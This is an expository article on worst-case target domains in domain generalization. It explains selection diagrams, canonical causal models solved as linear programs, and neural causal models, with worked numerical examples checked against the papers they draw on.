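# Worst-case target domains built with structural causal models, and what they show about benchmark results

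## What is a worst-case target domain, and how does it differ from a held-out one?

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a classifier on data from several settings and then using it in another setting from which there is no data. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic model trained on the records of two other hospitals. Each setting is a domain, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The source domains supply the training data, and the target domain is where the classifier is used.

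Researchers usually estimate a classifier's performance in the target domain by holding one domain out of training and measuring the classifier's errors there. A worst-case target domain is instead the one in which a given classifier does worst, among all the target domains that fit both the source data and a stated set of causal assumptions. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) offer what they describe as the first general technique for estimating how badly a classifier does in that worst case.

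### Domains, causal models and selection diagrams

Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient: whether the patient is over 60 (A), has a certain disease (Y), and tests positive on a blood test (T). A simple classifier predicts disease exactly when the test is positive. The classifier's risk in a domain is its expected loss there. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate.

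A structural causal model (SCM) of this hospital is a recipe for producing patients:

$$A \leftarrow U_A, \qquad Y \leftarrow A \cdot U_Y, \qquad T \leftarrow Y \oplus U_T$$

The symbol ⊕ (xor) gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. The U terms are unobserved noise. Suppose $U_T$ equals 1 for 5% of patients. The test then disagrees with the disease for exactly those patients, so the classifier's risk is 5%. In general, an SCM has four parts: observed variables, unobserved variables, a function for each observed variable, and a distribution over the unobserved variables. Drawing the noise from its distribution and applying the functions gives a joint distribution over the observed variables, which the SCM is said to entail.

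A variable's mechanism is its function together with the distribution of the noise that enters it. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input, so here the graph is A → Y → T. If an unrecorded drug both causes the disease and interferes with the test, the noise terms of Y and T share a component. The drug is then an unobserved confounder, which is drawn as a double-headed arrow between Y and T.

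Another hospital buys a cheaper test kit, so $U_T$ equals 1 for 30% of its patients. The classifier's risk there is 30%, although nothing about the disease has changed. The discrepancy set of two domains contains the variables whose mechanisms may differ between them. In this example, it contains only T. A selection diagram is the causal graph plus a node S, with an arrow from S to every variable in the discrepancy set, so the only arrow added here is S → T.

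Listing a variable allows its mechanism to differ between the two domains but doesn't require it to, whereas leaving a variable out is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), who introduced these diagrams in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, also emphasize the missing arrows, because with a selection node on every variable, nothing learned in one domain carries over to the other. A variable's distribution can differ even when its mechanism is shared. If the hospital with the cheap kit also has older patients, the disease is more common there even though age leads to disease in the same way.

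### Three ways to train across several sources

Three standard training methods come up repeatedly in this literature.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the data from all sources and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss, regardless of which domain each example came from.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation, a summary computed from the inputs, for which the same classifier is best in every source domain. This search is hard to do exactly, so in practice IRM penalizes departures from that condition instead of requiring it.

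Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk across the source distributions. That worst-case risk bounds the classifier's risk on any mixture of the sources, but not on a target outside those mixtures.

### A running example with thirteen variables

Jalaldoust and colleagues build an artificial system, their Example 2, in which a low error in the sources can be badly misleading. It has ten binary causes $C_1, \dots, C_{10}$, a binary label Y, and two further binary features W and Z:

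$$Y \leftarrow U \oplus C_1 \oplus \dots \oplus C_{10}, \qquad W \leftarrow U \oplus U_W, \qquad Z \leftarrow \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } U_Z = 1 \\ W & \text{if } U_Z = 0 \end{cases}$$

The label Y is the parity of the ten causes (1 if an odd number of them are 1), flipped whenever the hidden variable U equals 1. W is a noisy copy of U, which makes U an unobserved confounder of Y and W. Z equals Y nine times in ten and W otherwise. The mechanisms of the causes and of W may change between domains, while those of Y and Z stay fixed.

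| Probability of a 1 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| each cause $C_j$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $U$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $U_W$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| $U_Z$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first of three classifiers, $h_1(c,w)$, takes the parity of the causes and flips it when W is 1, using W as a stand-in for the hidden U. The second, $h_2(c)$, uses the parity alone, and the third, $h_3(z)$, outputs Z.

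Substituting the formula for W into $h_1$ gives a prediction of $Y \oplus U_W$, which is wrong exactly when $U_W = 1$. Its risk is therefore 1% and 2% in the sources and 50% in the target. The prediction of $h_2$ is wrong exactly when U = 1, so its risk is 20% in every domain.

$h_3$ is wrong only when Z copies W (one case in ten) and W differs from Y. W and Y differ when $U_W \oplus C_1 \oplus \dots \oplus C_{10} = 1$. Ten independent causes that each equal 1 with probability p have odd parity with probability $(1-(1-2p)^{10})/2$, or about 44.6% in source 1. Allowing for $U_W$ raises this to 44.7%, and the risk is a tenth of that, about 4.5%. In source 2 the causes are fair coins, so W and Y differ half the time and the risk is 5%. In the target $U_W$ is a fair coin, so the risk is also 5%.

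| Classifier | Source 1: by hand (in the paper) | Source 2: by hand (in the paper) | Chosen target: by hand (in the paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1(c,w)$ | 1% (1%) | 2% (4%) | 50% (49%) |
| $h_2(c)$ | 20% (20%) | 20% (20%) | 20% (20%) |
| $h_3(z)$ | 4.5% (3%) | 5% (5%) | 5% (4%) |

The printed figures are slightly off. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim's slides for *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* give 1%, 2% and 50% for the classifier that uses the causes and W, which agrees with the hand calculation, but keep 3%, 5% and 4% for the classifier that repeats Z. These differences don't change the ranking of the classifiers in any domain.

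Of these three classifiers, ERM picks $h_1$, which has the lowest pooled error. Group DRO also picks it, since its error is only 2% in its worst source. So does IRM in its exact form with 0-1 loss, because $h_1$ has the lowest error and meets the invariance condition: in both sources, the best prediction given the output of $h_1$ is that output itself. All three methods therefore pick a classifier that does no better than chance in the target. The target has $U_W = 1$ 50% of the time, far outside the range of 1% to 2% covered by mixtures of the two sources.

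A popular remedy for this is to predict from only the direct causes of the label. That gives $h_2$, which is stable but wrong one time in five. The best of the three in the target is $h_3$, which uses an effect of Y and none of its causes. It works because the mechanism of Z does not change between domains.

### When source data settle the target risk

A target quantity is transportable when the source data and the selection diagram determine it uniquely. The risk of $h_2$ in Example 2 is transportable. In both sources, the label differs from the parity of the causes 20% of the time, whatever values the causes take, and the diagram implies that this also holds in the target. We don't know how often each combination of values occurs in the target, but the risk is 20% regardless, because it is a weighted average of rates that all equal 20%.

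The risk of $h_1$ is not transportable. It equals the probability that W differs from U in the target, and nothing in the sources constrains this probability because the mechanism of W may change. The target where it is 50% is consistent with everything known, as are targets where it is 3% or 70%. Jalaldoust and colleagues stress that this uncertainty comes from the variety of possible targets and remains however large the source samples grow.

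It might seem that non-transportable risks should be rare, at least when the relation between inputs and label is stable. They are common even then. Under covariate shift, the textbook case in which only the distribution of the inputs x changes, the target risk is

$$R_{P^*}(h) = \sum_{x,y} \mathcal{L}(y, h(x))\, P^1(y \mid x)\, P^*(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $P^1$ the source distribution and $P^*$ the target distribution. The last factor is unknown, so the risk usually is too. It cancels for $h_2$ only because that classifier is equally unreliable on every input.

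Summarizing the inputs can make the worst case worse. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, consider a classifier that sees only the sum of several binary inputs. To put numbers on their argument, suppose there are two inputs, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when only the first is on and 0.2 when only the second is. Both cases give a sum of 1, so the probability that the label is 1 given that sum could be anything between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on how common each case is in the target domain. A weighted sum with random weights avoids this problem because it almost surely determines the individual inputs.

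A classifier whose risk is not transportable can still be better than one whose risk is. In the example, the risk of $h_3$ is a tenth of the probability that W and Y differ. That probability depends on mechanisms that may change, so the risk is not transportable. But it can never exceed 10%, while the risk of $h_2$ is transportable and is 20% in every possible target. Accepting only classifiers with transportable risk would therefore rule out the better one.

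### The worst case as a maximum over causal models

For a risk that the sources do not settle, one can still ask how high it could go. Jalaldoust and colleagues define the worst-case risk of a classifier h as

$$R_{\mathcal{G}^{\Delta},\,\mathbb{P}}(h) \;:=\; \max_{\substack{\mathbb{M}_0 \text{ entails } \mathbb{P} \\ \text{and induces } \mathcal{G}^{\Delta}}} R_{P^{\mathcal{M}_0^*}}(h)$$

$\mathbb{P}$ is the set of source distributions, and $\mathcal{G}^{\Delta}$ is the selection diagram. $\mathbb{M}_0$ is a tuple of SCMs, one for each source and one, $\mathcal{M}_0^*$, for the target. A tuple is admissible if its source models entail exactly the source distributions and the tuple induces the selection diagram, which means that the arrows match and any variable outside the discrepancy set of two domains has the same mechanism in both. The target distribution of an admissible tuple is a plausible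 target domain, and a worst-case target domain for h is a plausible one where h reaches the maximum.

The maximum runs over whole tuples, even though only the target model affects the risk, because the target model shares mechanisms with the source models. In Example 2, the target must use the same mechanism for Z as the sources, and the only evidence about that mechanism is how Z behaves in the sources. When there are unobserved confounders, several source models can produce the same data, and each may give the target a different mechanism, so the search has to consider all of them.

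If the selection diagram is right, the true target domain is among the plausible ones, so the classifier's risk there is at most the worst-case risk. This bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound can be guaranteed from the same information. The definition doesn't consider likelihood, so a target domain counts as plausible if the data and the diagram don't rule it out, even if it would look strange to someone who knew the field.

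There is a technicality in the word "maximum". Jalaldoust and colleagues assume that every combination of values has positive probability, so plausible domains may approach an extreme risk without quite reaching it. (Example 2 itself breaks this assumption, since Z can't be 0 when Y and W are both 1, but that does no harm to the arithmetic here.)

### A held-out domain is one fixed point

The "chosen target" in Example 2 serves as a held-out domain. It is fixed in advance, with $U_W$ a fair coin, and all three classifiers face the same distribution. The 50% error of $h_1$ on this target is informative, but a different target could have given almost any error. If $U_W$ had been 1 only 3% of the time, $h_1$ would have looked like the best of the three.

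A worst-case domain depends on the classifier. Jalaldoust and colleagues write that their search "does not commit to one held-out domain" and instead constructs a model tailored to the classifier under test. Two classifiers for Example 2 show how this differs from choosing a harder test set. One always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Because the mechanisms of the causes may change, there is a plausible target in which the parity is nearly always odd. The label is then 1 about 80% of the time, so the classifier that always predicts 0 has a risk of about 80%. In another plausible target the parity is nearly always even, and the classifier that always predicts 1 has a risk of about 80%. Both therefore have a worst-case risk of about 80%. But in any single domain exactly one of them is right about each example, so their error rates add up to 100%, and no held-out domain could give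 80% for both.

When two classifiers are compared by worst-case risk, each is normally measured on a different distribution, whereas their held-out errors are measured on the same one. Held-out errors are therefore useful for finding out which classifier does better in that one domain. Worst-case risk gives an upper limit on a classifier's risk across all the domains that the assumptions allow.

A held-out error therefore can't exceed the worst-case risk as long as the held-out domain is itself plausible. But a hospital that defines the disease differently has a new mechanism for Y, and if the diagram rules that out, the hospital isn't a plausible domain and errors there could exceed the worst-case risk. A held-out test has the advantage here because it uses real data and needs no causal diagram, whereas a worst-case domain is only as reliable as the diagram used to construct it.

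### Where the idea comes from

Reasoning over all the models that fit the data is older than domain generalization. In *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data*, Balke and Pearl (1996) studied trials that assign treatment at random but in which some participants don't follow their assignment. Data from such trials confine the average treatment effect to a range, without determining it exactly. Balke and Pearl gave formulas for the tightest possible range, which they developed further in a 1997 journal article.

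The question of moving findings between populations got its formal treatment in the 2011 paper by Pearl and Bareinboim. Their opening case is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, the New York effect follows by reweighting:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

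where do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. Now let z be language skill instead, a mere proxy for age. If New Yorkers are no older and just acquire the skill earlier, reweighting is a mistake and the Los Angeles result applies as it stands. The observed difference in z could be identical in the two stories. Only knowledge of the mechanism behind it can determine the right formula, which is why this line of work begins from a causal graph and does not try to read everything off the data.

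The 2011 theory lacked a complete procedure for deciding when such a transfer is possible, and *Transportability of Causal Effects* (2012) supplied a necessary and sufficient condition. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states the requirement that the target quantity be uniquely computable in any model that induces the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, describe transportability as a "license to transfer causal effects" from experiments to a new population in which only observation is possible. Unlike domain generalization, that setting includes observational data from the target.

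Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extended the theory to classifiers trained without target data. They asked which representations of the inputs allow the label's distribution in the target domain to be determined from the source domains. In simulations with randomly generated SCMs, regression on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing. A predictor built on the best invariant feature improved on that. The transported predictor clearly outperformed both when samples were large, but it had the advantage of being given the selection diagram.

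But their criterion is yes-or-no, and $h_3$ fails it while outperforming a classifier that passes. Partial transportability, the subject of the 2024 conference paper, replaces the yes-or-no answer with a bound, much as Balke and Pearl had done for treatment effects. The maximum is hard to compute because it ranges over infinitely many SCMs, with noise of any form and functions of any shape, and an algorithm can't enumerate them. For discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues use canonical models, a finite substitute that goes back to Balke and Pearl's 1997 article.

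## How can a search cover every causal model that fits the graph and the data?

A canonical model replaces the unobserved noise of an SCM with a finite list of cases. This is possible when every observed variable has finitely many values, because the noise, however complicated, can then affect those variables in only finitely many ways.

### Eight types for two variables

In the bow graph, X causes Y and a hidden variable U affects both. Here, X and Y are binary, with X = 1 if a person takes a preventive medicine and Y = 1 if the person falls ill. U stands for everything unrecorded that influences either one.

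U could be one coin flip, a normally distributed number or a list of a thousand genes. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, note that it isn't clear how existing optimization procedures could search all these possibilities.

The way out is to look at what a single value of U does. Once U has a definite value, X is either 0 or 1. Y may still depend on X, so the value of U leaves a rule for turning x into y, and there are only four such rules:

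| Rule for Y | Y if X = 0 | Y if X = 1 | In the medicine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | healthy either way |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | ill either way |
| copy | 0 | 1 | the medicine causes the illness |
| opposite | 1 | 0 | the medicine prevents the illness |

Every value of U therefore belongs to one of 2 × 4 = 8 types, each pairing a value of X with a rule for Y. Two values of the same type are interchangeable because they lead to the same X and Y, and would also lead to the same Y if someone set X by hand. So all that matters about U is the probability of each type.

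So eight non-negative numbers that add up to 1 describe the whole model. An algorithm can search the set of all such lists, which is a simplex, a bounded region with flat sides. This simplex has seven dimensions because any seven of the numbers determine the eighth.

No amount of data on X and Y alone can determine a person's type. For example, someone who takes the medicine and stays healthy could be "always 0" or "opposite". Several models therefore fit the same source, and they can make different predictions for a target where different people take the medicine.

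### From one graph to all graphs

Balke and Pearl used this device for the trials with noncompliance described above. Those trials have three binary variables: assignment Z, treatment X and outcome Y. Each participant has one of four rules for how treatment responds to assignment and one of four for how outcome responds to treatment, which makes 16 types. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke, 2013; first published in 1994) explains that one can calculate exactly what would have happened under a different action given a prior probability over the mechanisms, but can calculate only bounds from conditional probabilities of observed variables alone.

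Zhang and colleagues show the reduction at work on a continuous noise variable. Their hidden $U_2$ is uniform between 0 and 3. X is 1 when $U_2$ lies between z and z + 2, and Y is 1 when $U_2$ is below x or above x + 2. Working through the inequalities splits the interval into three pieces:

| Value of $U_2$ | Rule for X | Rule for Y |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | opposite of Z | copy of X |
| 1 to 2 | always 1 | always 0 |
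| above 2 | copy of Z | opposite of X |

An infinite range of noise values thus amounts to three of the 16 types, each with probability 1/3.

Balke and Pearl's construction does not carry over directly to other graphs. Zhang and colleagues' main result is a version that works for every causal graph over finite variables. Any SCM has a canonical counterpart with the same graph that matches it on everything observed, on the effects of all interventions, and on all counterfactuals (what would have happened to the same individual under a different action). For the bow graph, the canonical SCM gives each type the probability that the original noise puts on it.

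The substitute must match the observed data and also give the right Y for values of X that a person didn't receive, because a target domain may combine Y's mechanism with a different way of choosing X.

They also tested the method on the bow graph, using it to bound the probability that Y would be 1 if X were 1 and 0 if X were 0, which is the share of the "copy" type. This share can be zero, and it can't exceed P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0), because X and Y are always equal for people of that type. In a randomly generated model where the true share was 0.1867, the exact range was 0 to 0.6775, and their algorithm recovered that range from 1,000 observations.

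### Theorem 1

Jalaldoust and colleagues extend canonical models from one domain to several. They give each source and the target its own canonical model, written $\mathcal{N}^1, \dots, \mathcal{N}^K$ and $\mathcal{N}^*$. Each variable V has a type $R_V$, which picks the function from V's observed causes to V. Their Theorem 1 concerns the following problem, stated here for a classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\mathcal{N}^1,\dots,\mathcal{N}^K,\,\mathcal{N}^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{P^{\mathcal{N}^*}}\big[\mathcal{L}(Y, h(\mathbf{X}))\big]$$

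subject to

$$P^{\mathcal{N}^i}(\mathbf{v}) = P^i(\mathbf{v}) \;\text{ for every source } i, \qquad P^{\mathcal{N}^i}(r_V) = P^{\mathcal{N}^j}(r_V) \;\text{ whenever } V \notin \Delta_{ij}.$$

Here **v** is a combination of values of all the observed variables, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the discrepancy set of domains i and j, either of which may be the target. The first condition makes each source model reproduce its data. The printed theorem also applies this condition to the target, which must be a mistake, since there is no data from the target. The second condition gives each type of a variable the same probability in two domains that share the variable's mechanism. The functions need no condition, because every canonical model uses the same list of functions and only the probabilities differ.

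The theorem states that the maximum is a tight upper bound on the target loss, meaning that no smaller bound would be safe. The bound is safe because every admissible tuple has a canonical counterpart with the same target distribution, so the search can't leave out a bad target. The argument for tightness is that canonical models are themselves SCMs, so the search shouldn't include an impossible target. Even a tight bound may be far above the risk in the domain where someone uses the classifier.

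### Example 3 as a linear program

Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate the method on the bow graph with two sources:

$$\text{Source 1:}\quad X \leftarrow U_X \oplus U_{XY}, \quad Y \leftarrow (X \oplus U_{XY}) \oplus U_Y$$

$$\text{Source 2:}\quad X \leftarrow U_X \oplus U_{XY}, \quad Y \leftarrow (X \oplus U_{XY}) \lor U_Y$$

The operator ∨ (or) gives 1 when at least one input is 1. In both sources, $U_{XY}$ equals 1 with probability 0.95 and $U_Y$ equals 1 with probability 0.05. $U_X$ equals 1 with probability 0.2 in source 1 and 0.9 in source 2. The classifier is h(x) = ¬x, which predicts the opposite of X. The target shares Y's mechanism with source 1 and X's mechanism with source 2.

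In both sources $X \oplus U_{XY}$ is just $U_X$. So in source 1, Y is $U_X \oplus U_Y$, and in source 2 it is $U_X \lor U_Y$. Adding up the probabilities of the noise combinations gives the joint distributions:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.0475 | 0.04975 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.7225 | 0.09025 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.1825 | 0.85525 |
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.0475 | 0.00475 |
| P(X = 1) | 0.77 | 0.14 |
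| Risk of ¬x | 0.095 | 0.0545 |

For instance, source 1 produces X = 1 and Y = 0 in two cases. In the first, $U_X = 0$, $U_{XY} = 1$ and $U_Y = 0$, which has probability 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.722. In the second, all three values are flipped, which has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The classifier is wrong exactly when X and Y are equal, so its risk is the sum of the first and fourth rows. The paper gives slightly higher source risks than these sums, about 0.11 and 0.06.

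The unknowns are the eight type probabilities in each of the three domains. Let $p^1$ and $p^*$ be those of source 1 and the target, with the value of X first and the rule for Y second. The problem is to maximize

$$p^*(0, \text{always 0}) + p^*(1, \text{always 1}) + p^*(0, \text{copy}) + p^*(1, \text{copy}),$$

the total probability of the types for which Y equals X. Source 1 contributes four equations:

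$$\begin{aligned}
p^1(1, \text{always 1}) + p^1(1, \text{copy}) &= 0.0475\\
p^1(1, \text{always 0}) + p^1(1, \text{opposite}) &= 0.7225\\
p^1(0, \text{always 1}) + p^1(0, \text{opposite}) &= 0.1825\\
p^1(0, \text{always 0}) + p^1(0, \text{copy}) &= 0.0475
\end{aligned}$$

Each rule for Y must be as common in the target as in source 1. The target shares only P(X = 1) = 0.14 with source 2, because Y's mechanism may be different in source 2. The objective and all the conditions are sums of unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

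The paper sets up the program but doesn't print a solution. The solution below is a hand calculation. It begins with one way to satisfy the source-1 equations:

| Source 1 | always 0 | always 1 | copy | opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0.1825 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.23 |
| X = 1 | 0.7225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Total | 0.7225 | 0.1825 | 0.095 | 0 | 1 |

The target must keep the column totals, but its row totals are 0.86 and 0.14. How it fills the cells is otherwise free. To make the classifier fail as often as possible, put all of X = 1 together with "always 1":

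| Target | always 0 | always 1 | copy | opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | **0.7225** | 0.0425 | **0.095** | 0 | 0.86 |
| X = 1 | 0 | **0.14** | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.7225 | 0.1825 | 0.095 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier is wrong in the cells in bold, so its risk is 0.7225 + 0.095 + 0.14 = 0.9575.

No other choice of types can do worse. In source 1, 18.25% of cases have X = 0 and Y = 1. All of them must follow the rule "always 1" or "opposite", since no other rule gives Y = 1 when X = 0. At least 18.25% of target cases must then follow one of these rules as well. Only 14% of target cases have X = 1, so at least 4.25% combine one of these rules with X = 0. In those cases Y is 1, as the classifier predicts. It is therefore right at least 4.25% of the time, and its risk can't exceed 95.75%. (This optimum has no cases with X = 1 and Y = 0, so if every combination must have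 positive probability, plausible targets only approach it.)

A classifier that is wrong in about 10% of cases in one source and about 5% in the other can thus be wrong in nearly 96% of cases in a plausible target. This conflicts with the worst case of 18% that Jalaldoust and colleagues report for the same classifier, as discussed with their other results below.

The medicine example shows how this could happen. In source 1, most people who take the medicine would have stayed healthy without it, and many who don't take it would have fallen ill even with it. Predicting that people who take the medicine will be healthy therefore works well, even if the medicine does nothing. In the worst-case target, only people who fall ill regardless take the medicine, and most of the others are healthy without it. Source 2 shows how many people take the medicine in the target, but not which people.

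The classifier could have a low error rate in the actual target. If one combines the printed formulas, taking Y's from source 1 and X's from source 2 with independent noise terms, the classifier is wrong exactly when $U_Y = U_{XY}$, which happens 9.5% of the time. Another plausible target produces no errors. If most cases in source 1 follow the rule "opposite", one can fill the target table so that Y never equals X. The data and the diagram therefore narrow the risk only to a range from 0 to 95.75%.

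In their slides, Jalaldoust and colleagues swap the two sources, taking X's mechanism from source 1 and Y's from source 2. By the same argument, the worst-case error is then 91.475%. In source 2, 85.525% of cases have X = 0 and Y = 1, but only 77% of target cases have X = 1, so the classifier must be right about the remaining 8.525%.

### Does it matter how the types are paired?

The second condition of Theorem 1 requires $R_X$ to have the same distribution in two domains and, separately, requires the same of $R_Y$. It doesn't require the domains to match in how often each type of X occurs with each type of Y, so it can lose information when the two variables share a hidden cause.

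In a bow graph with a single source, a target that shares both mechanisms with the source has the same functions and the same distribution of the hidden cause. The target distribution must therefore equal the source distribution. For example, if the source has P(1,0) = P(0,1) = 0.49 and P(1,1) = P(0,0) = 0.01, with X first, then h(x) = ¬x is wrong 2% of the time in the source, and its risk in the target is also 2%.

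The printed condition permits something else. In one model that fits the source, the rules for Y are "always 0" with probability 0.49, "always 1" with 0.49 and "copy" with 0.02:

| | always 0 | always 1 | copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, X = 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Source, X = 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Permitted target, X = 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Permitted target, X = 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

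The target has the same row and column totals as the source, so each variable's types are as common as before. But Y now always equals X, and the classifier is wrong every time. The program returns a worst-case risk of 100%, which is a valid upper bound but far above the correct answer of 2%.

$R_X$ and $R_Y$ are correlated because a hidden cause enters both mechanisms, and the distribution of that cause is part of what the two domains share. Defending the printed condition by treating them as two separate noise terms that happen to be correlated leaves this out, even though it satisfies the literal definition of a discrepancy set, which requires only that each term keep its own distribution. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jalaldoust and colleagues accept that the hidden cause's distribution is shared. When no selection node points at any variable in a c-component (a group of variables linked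 by hidden common causes), they carry over the joint behaviour of the whole group from the source.

Zhang and colleagues also account for this. Their formulas multiply the probabilities of types across separate c-components, but use only the joint probability of a combination of types within a c-component. In the example above, requiring $P^{\mathcal{N}^1}(r_X, r_Y) = P^{\mathcal{N}^*}(r_X, r_Y)$ restores the correct answer of 2%.

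The 95.75% in Example 3 doesn't depend on this gap. The target shares only one mechanism with each source there, so neither source fixes the pairing. To confirm this, one can build all three domains from a single hidden cause whose distribution never changes. Divide its values into five groups:

| Share of values | Rule for Y in source 1 and target | X in source 1 | X in source 2 and target |
|---|---|---|---|
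| 14% | always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.25% | always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 72.25% | always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.75% | copy | 1 | 0 |
| 4.75% | copy | 0 | 0 |

The values of X and Y for source 1 reproduce its joint distribution exactly. Source 2 has the right share of X = 1, and it has its own function for Y, which can split the groups further to match the rest of its data. In the target, the classifier is right only about the second group. The worst case therefore comes from ordinary SCMs that share their mechanisms in the full sense.

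### How the number of types grows

A binary variable with k binary causes has $2^k$ possible inputs, and a rule must choose an output for each of them. That gives $2^{2^k}$ rules:

| Observed causes | Possible inputs | Types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Within a c-component these numbers multiply. For a chain X → Y → Z in which one hidden cause links X with Y and another links Y with Z, the count is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. In larger graphs, independent hidden causes can also act together. Their probabilities then multiply, which turns the linear program into a polynomial one, and Zhang and colleagues warn that solving it can take exponential time.

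Both groups therefore also use random sampling. For Example 3, Jalaldoust and colleagues draw tables of type probabilities that fit the source data, draw a target table, and rescale it until its row and column totals match the relevant sources. They take the worst case from the upper end of the resulting risks, using 10,000 draws after discarding the first 2,000. For large problems, Zhang and colleagues have a variant that tracks only the noise states that the sampled data points currently occupy. They applied it to three variables with ten values each, where their formula gives 10 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ states. From 1,000 observations, they got a range of 0.49 to 0.85 for a probability whose true value was 0.64.

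In the thirteen-variable example of the previous section, the label has ten direct causes, so Y alone has about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ types. No computer could store a probability for each of them. In their slides, Jalaldoust and colleagues describe the canonical approach as accurate and sound but intractable in practice.

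## How do neural networks carry out the search when variables are many or are images?

A canonical model stores a probability for every type, which becomes impossible once a variable has more than a few causes. A neural causal model (NCM) is an SCM that avoids storing these probabilities by using a neural network to compute each variable from its causes and random noise. The search changes what the networks compute by adjusting their weights.

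### One network for each variable

Xia, Lee and colleagues introduced these models in *The Causal-Neural Connection* (NeurIPS 2021). Each variable in the causal graph has its own network, which takes as inputs the variable's direct causes and one or more noise terms drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two networks receive the same noise term when a hidden cause links their variables. If hidden causes link every pair in a group of variables, all of their networks receive the same noise term. In a chain X → Y → Z where one hidden cause links X with Y and another links Y with Z, there are two noise terms, and the network for Y receives both.

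Uniform noise is enough because a function can turn a uniform number into a draw from any distribution. For example, a variable that is 1 when U is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise equals 1 with probability 0.05. The network can learn this conversion along with the mechanism. Xia and colleagues prove that every SCM whose variables take finitely many values has a neural counterpart that matches it on observed data, interventions and counterfactuals, as its canonical counterpart does.

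The worst case for Example 3, calculated by hand in the previous section, can be written in this form. A single noise term U feeds the networks for X and Y:

| Network | Outputs 1 when |
|---|---|
| X in source 1 | U is between 0.1825 and 0.9525 |
| X in source 2 and the target | U is below 0.14 |
| Y in source 1 and the target | U is below 0.1825, or U is above 0.905 and X = 1 |
| Y in source 2 | U is below 0.04975 or between 0.14 and 0.99525 |

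These four functions reproduce both source distributions exactly and give the classifier ¬x a risk of 95.75% in the target. Each consists of a few steps, so a small network can approximate it closely. If a neural search on this example returns a lower risk, it failed to find functions that its networks can represent.

Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result, so it needs functions that change smoothly. A network for a yes-or-no variable therefore outputs a probability, and an extra random draw turns this into a 0 or a 1.

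Xia and colleagues stress that a neural causal model can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of interventions, because many settings of the weights fit the same data but imply different effects. To test whether the data determine an effect, they train two models on the same data, one to make the effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two values nearly coincide, they conclude that the data determine the effect. The search for a worst-case domain extends the maximizing half of this procedure to several domains.

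### How Theorem 2 encodes the assumptions

Jalaldoust and colleagues build one neural causal model for each source and one for the target. Let $\theta_V^i$ be the weights of the network for variable V in domain i, and let $D^i$ be the data from source i. Their Theorem 2 concerns the following problem, stated here for a classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\theta^1,\dots,\theta^K,\,\theta^*} \; \mathbb{E}_{P(\mathbf{v};\,\theta^*)}\big[\mathcal{L}(Y, h(\mathbf{X}))\big]$$

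subject to

$$\theta_V^i = \theta_V^j \;\text{ whenever } V \notin \Delta_{ij}, \qquad \theta^i \in \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\mathbf{v} \in D^i} \log P(\mathbf{v};\theta) \;\text{ for every source } i.$$

The first condition encodes the selection diagram. If two domains share a variable's mechanism, they use the same network with the same weights for that variable. In Example 3, the target uses source 1's network for Y and source 2's network for X.

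The second condition requires each source model to fit its data by maximum likelihood, which means its weights must give the observed data the highest possible probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, only models that reproduce the source distribution exactly reach this maximum. Many settings of the weights reach it, and the search picks the one that is worst for the classifier in the target domain.

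If no source domain shares a network with the target, training can change that network in any way that raises the classifier's loss. Training can also change a shared network, but only in ways that preserve the fit to the source data.

Sharing weights also avoids a gap in Theorem 1, whose condition, as printed, does not specify how the types of different variables are paired. If a target shares the mechanisms of both X and Y with a single source, it has the same two networks as that source, and the same uniform noise feeds both. The target and source distributions are therefore identical, and the classifier has the same risk in both.

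In practice, the search combines the loss and the fit into one objective:

$$\text{target risk} \;+\; \Lambda \times \text{log-likelihood of the source data}$$

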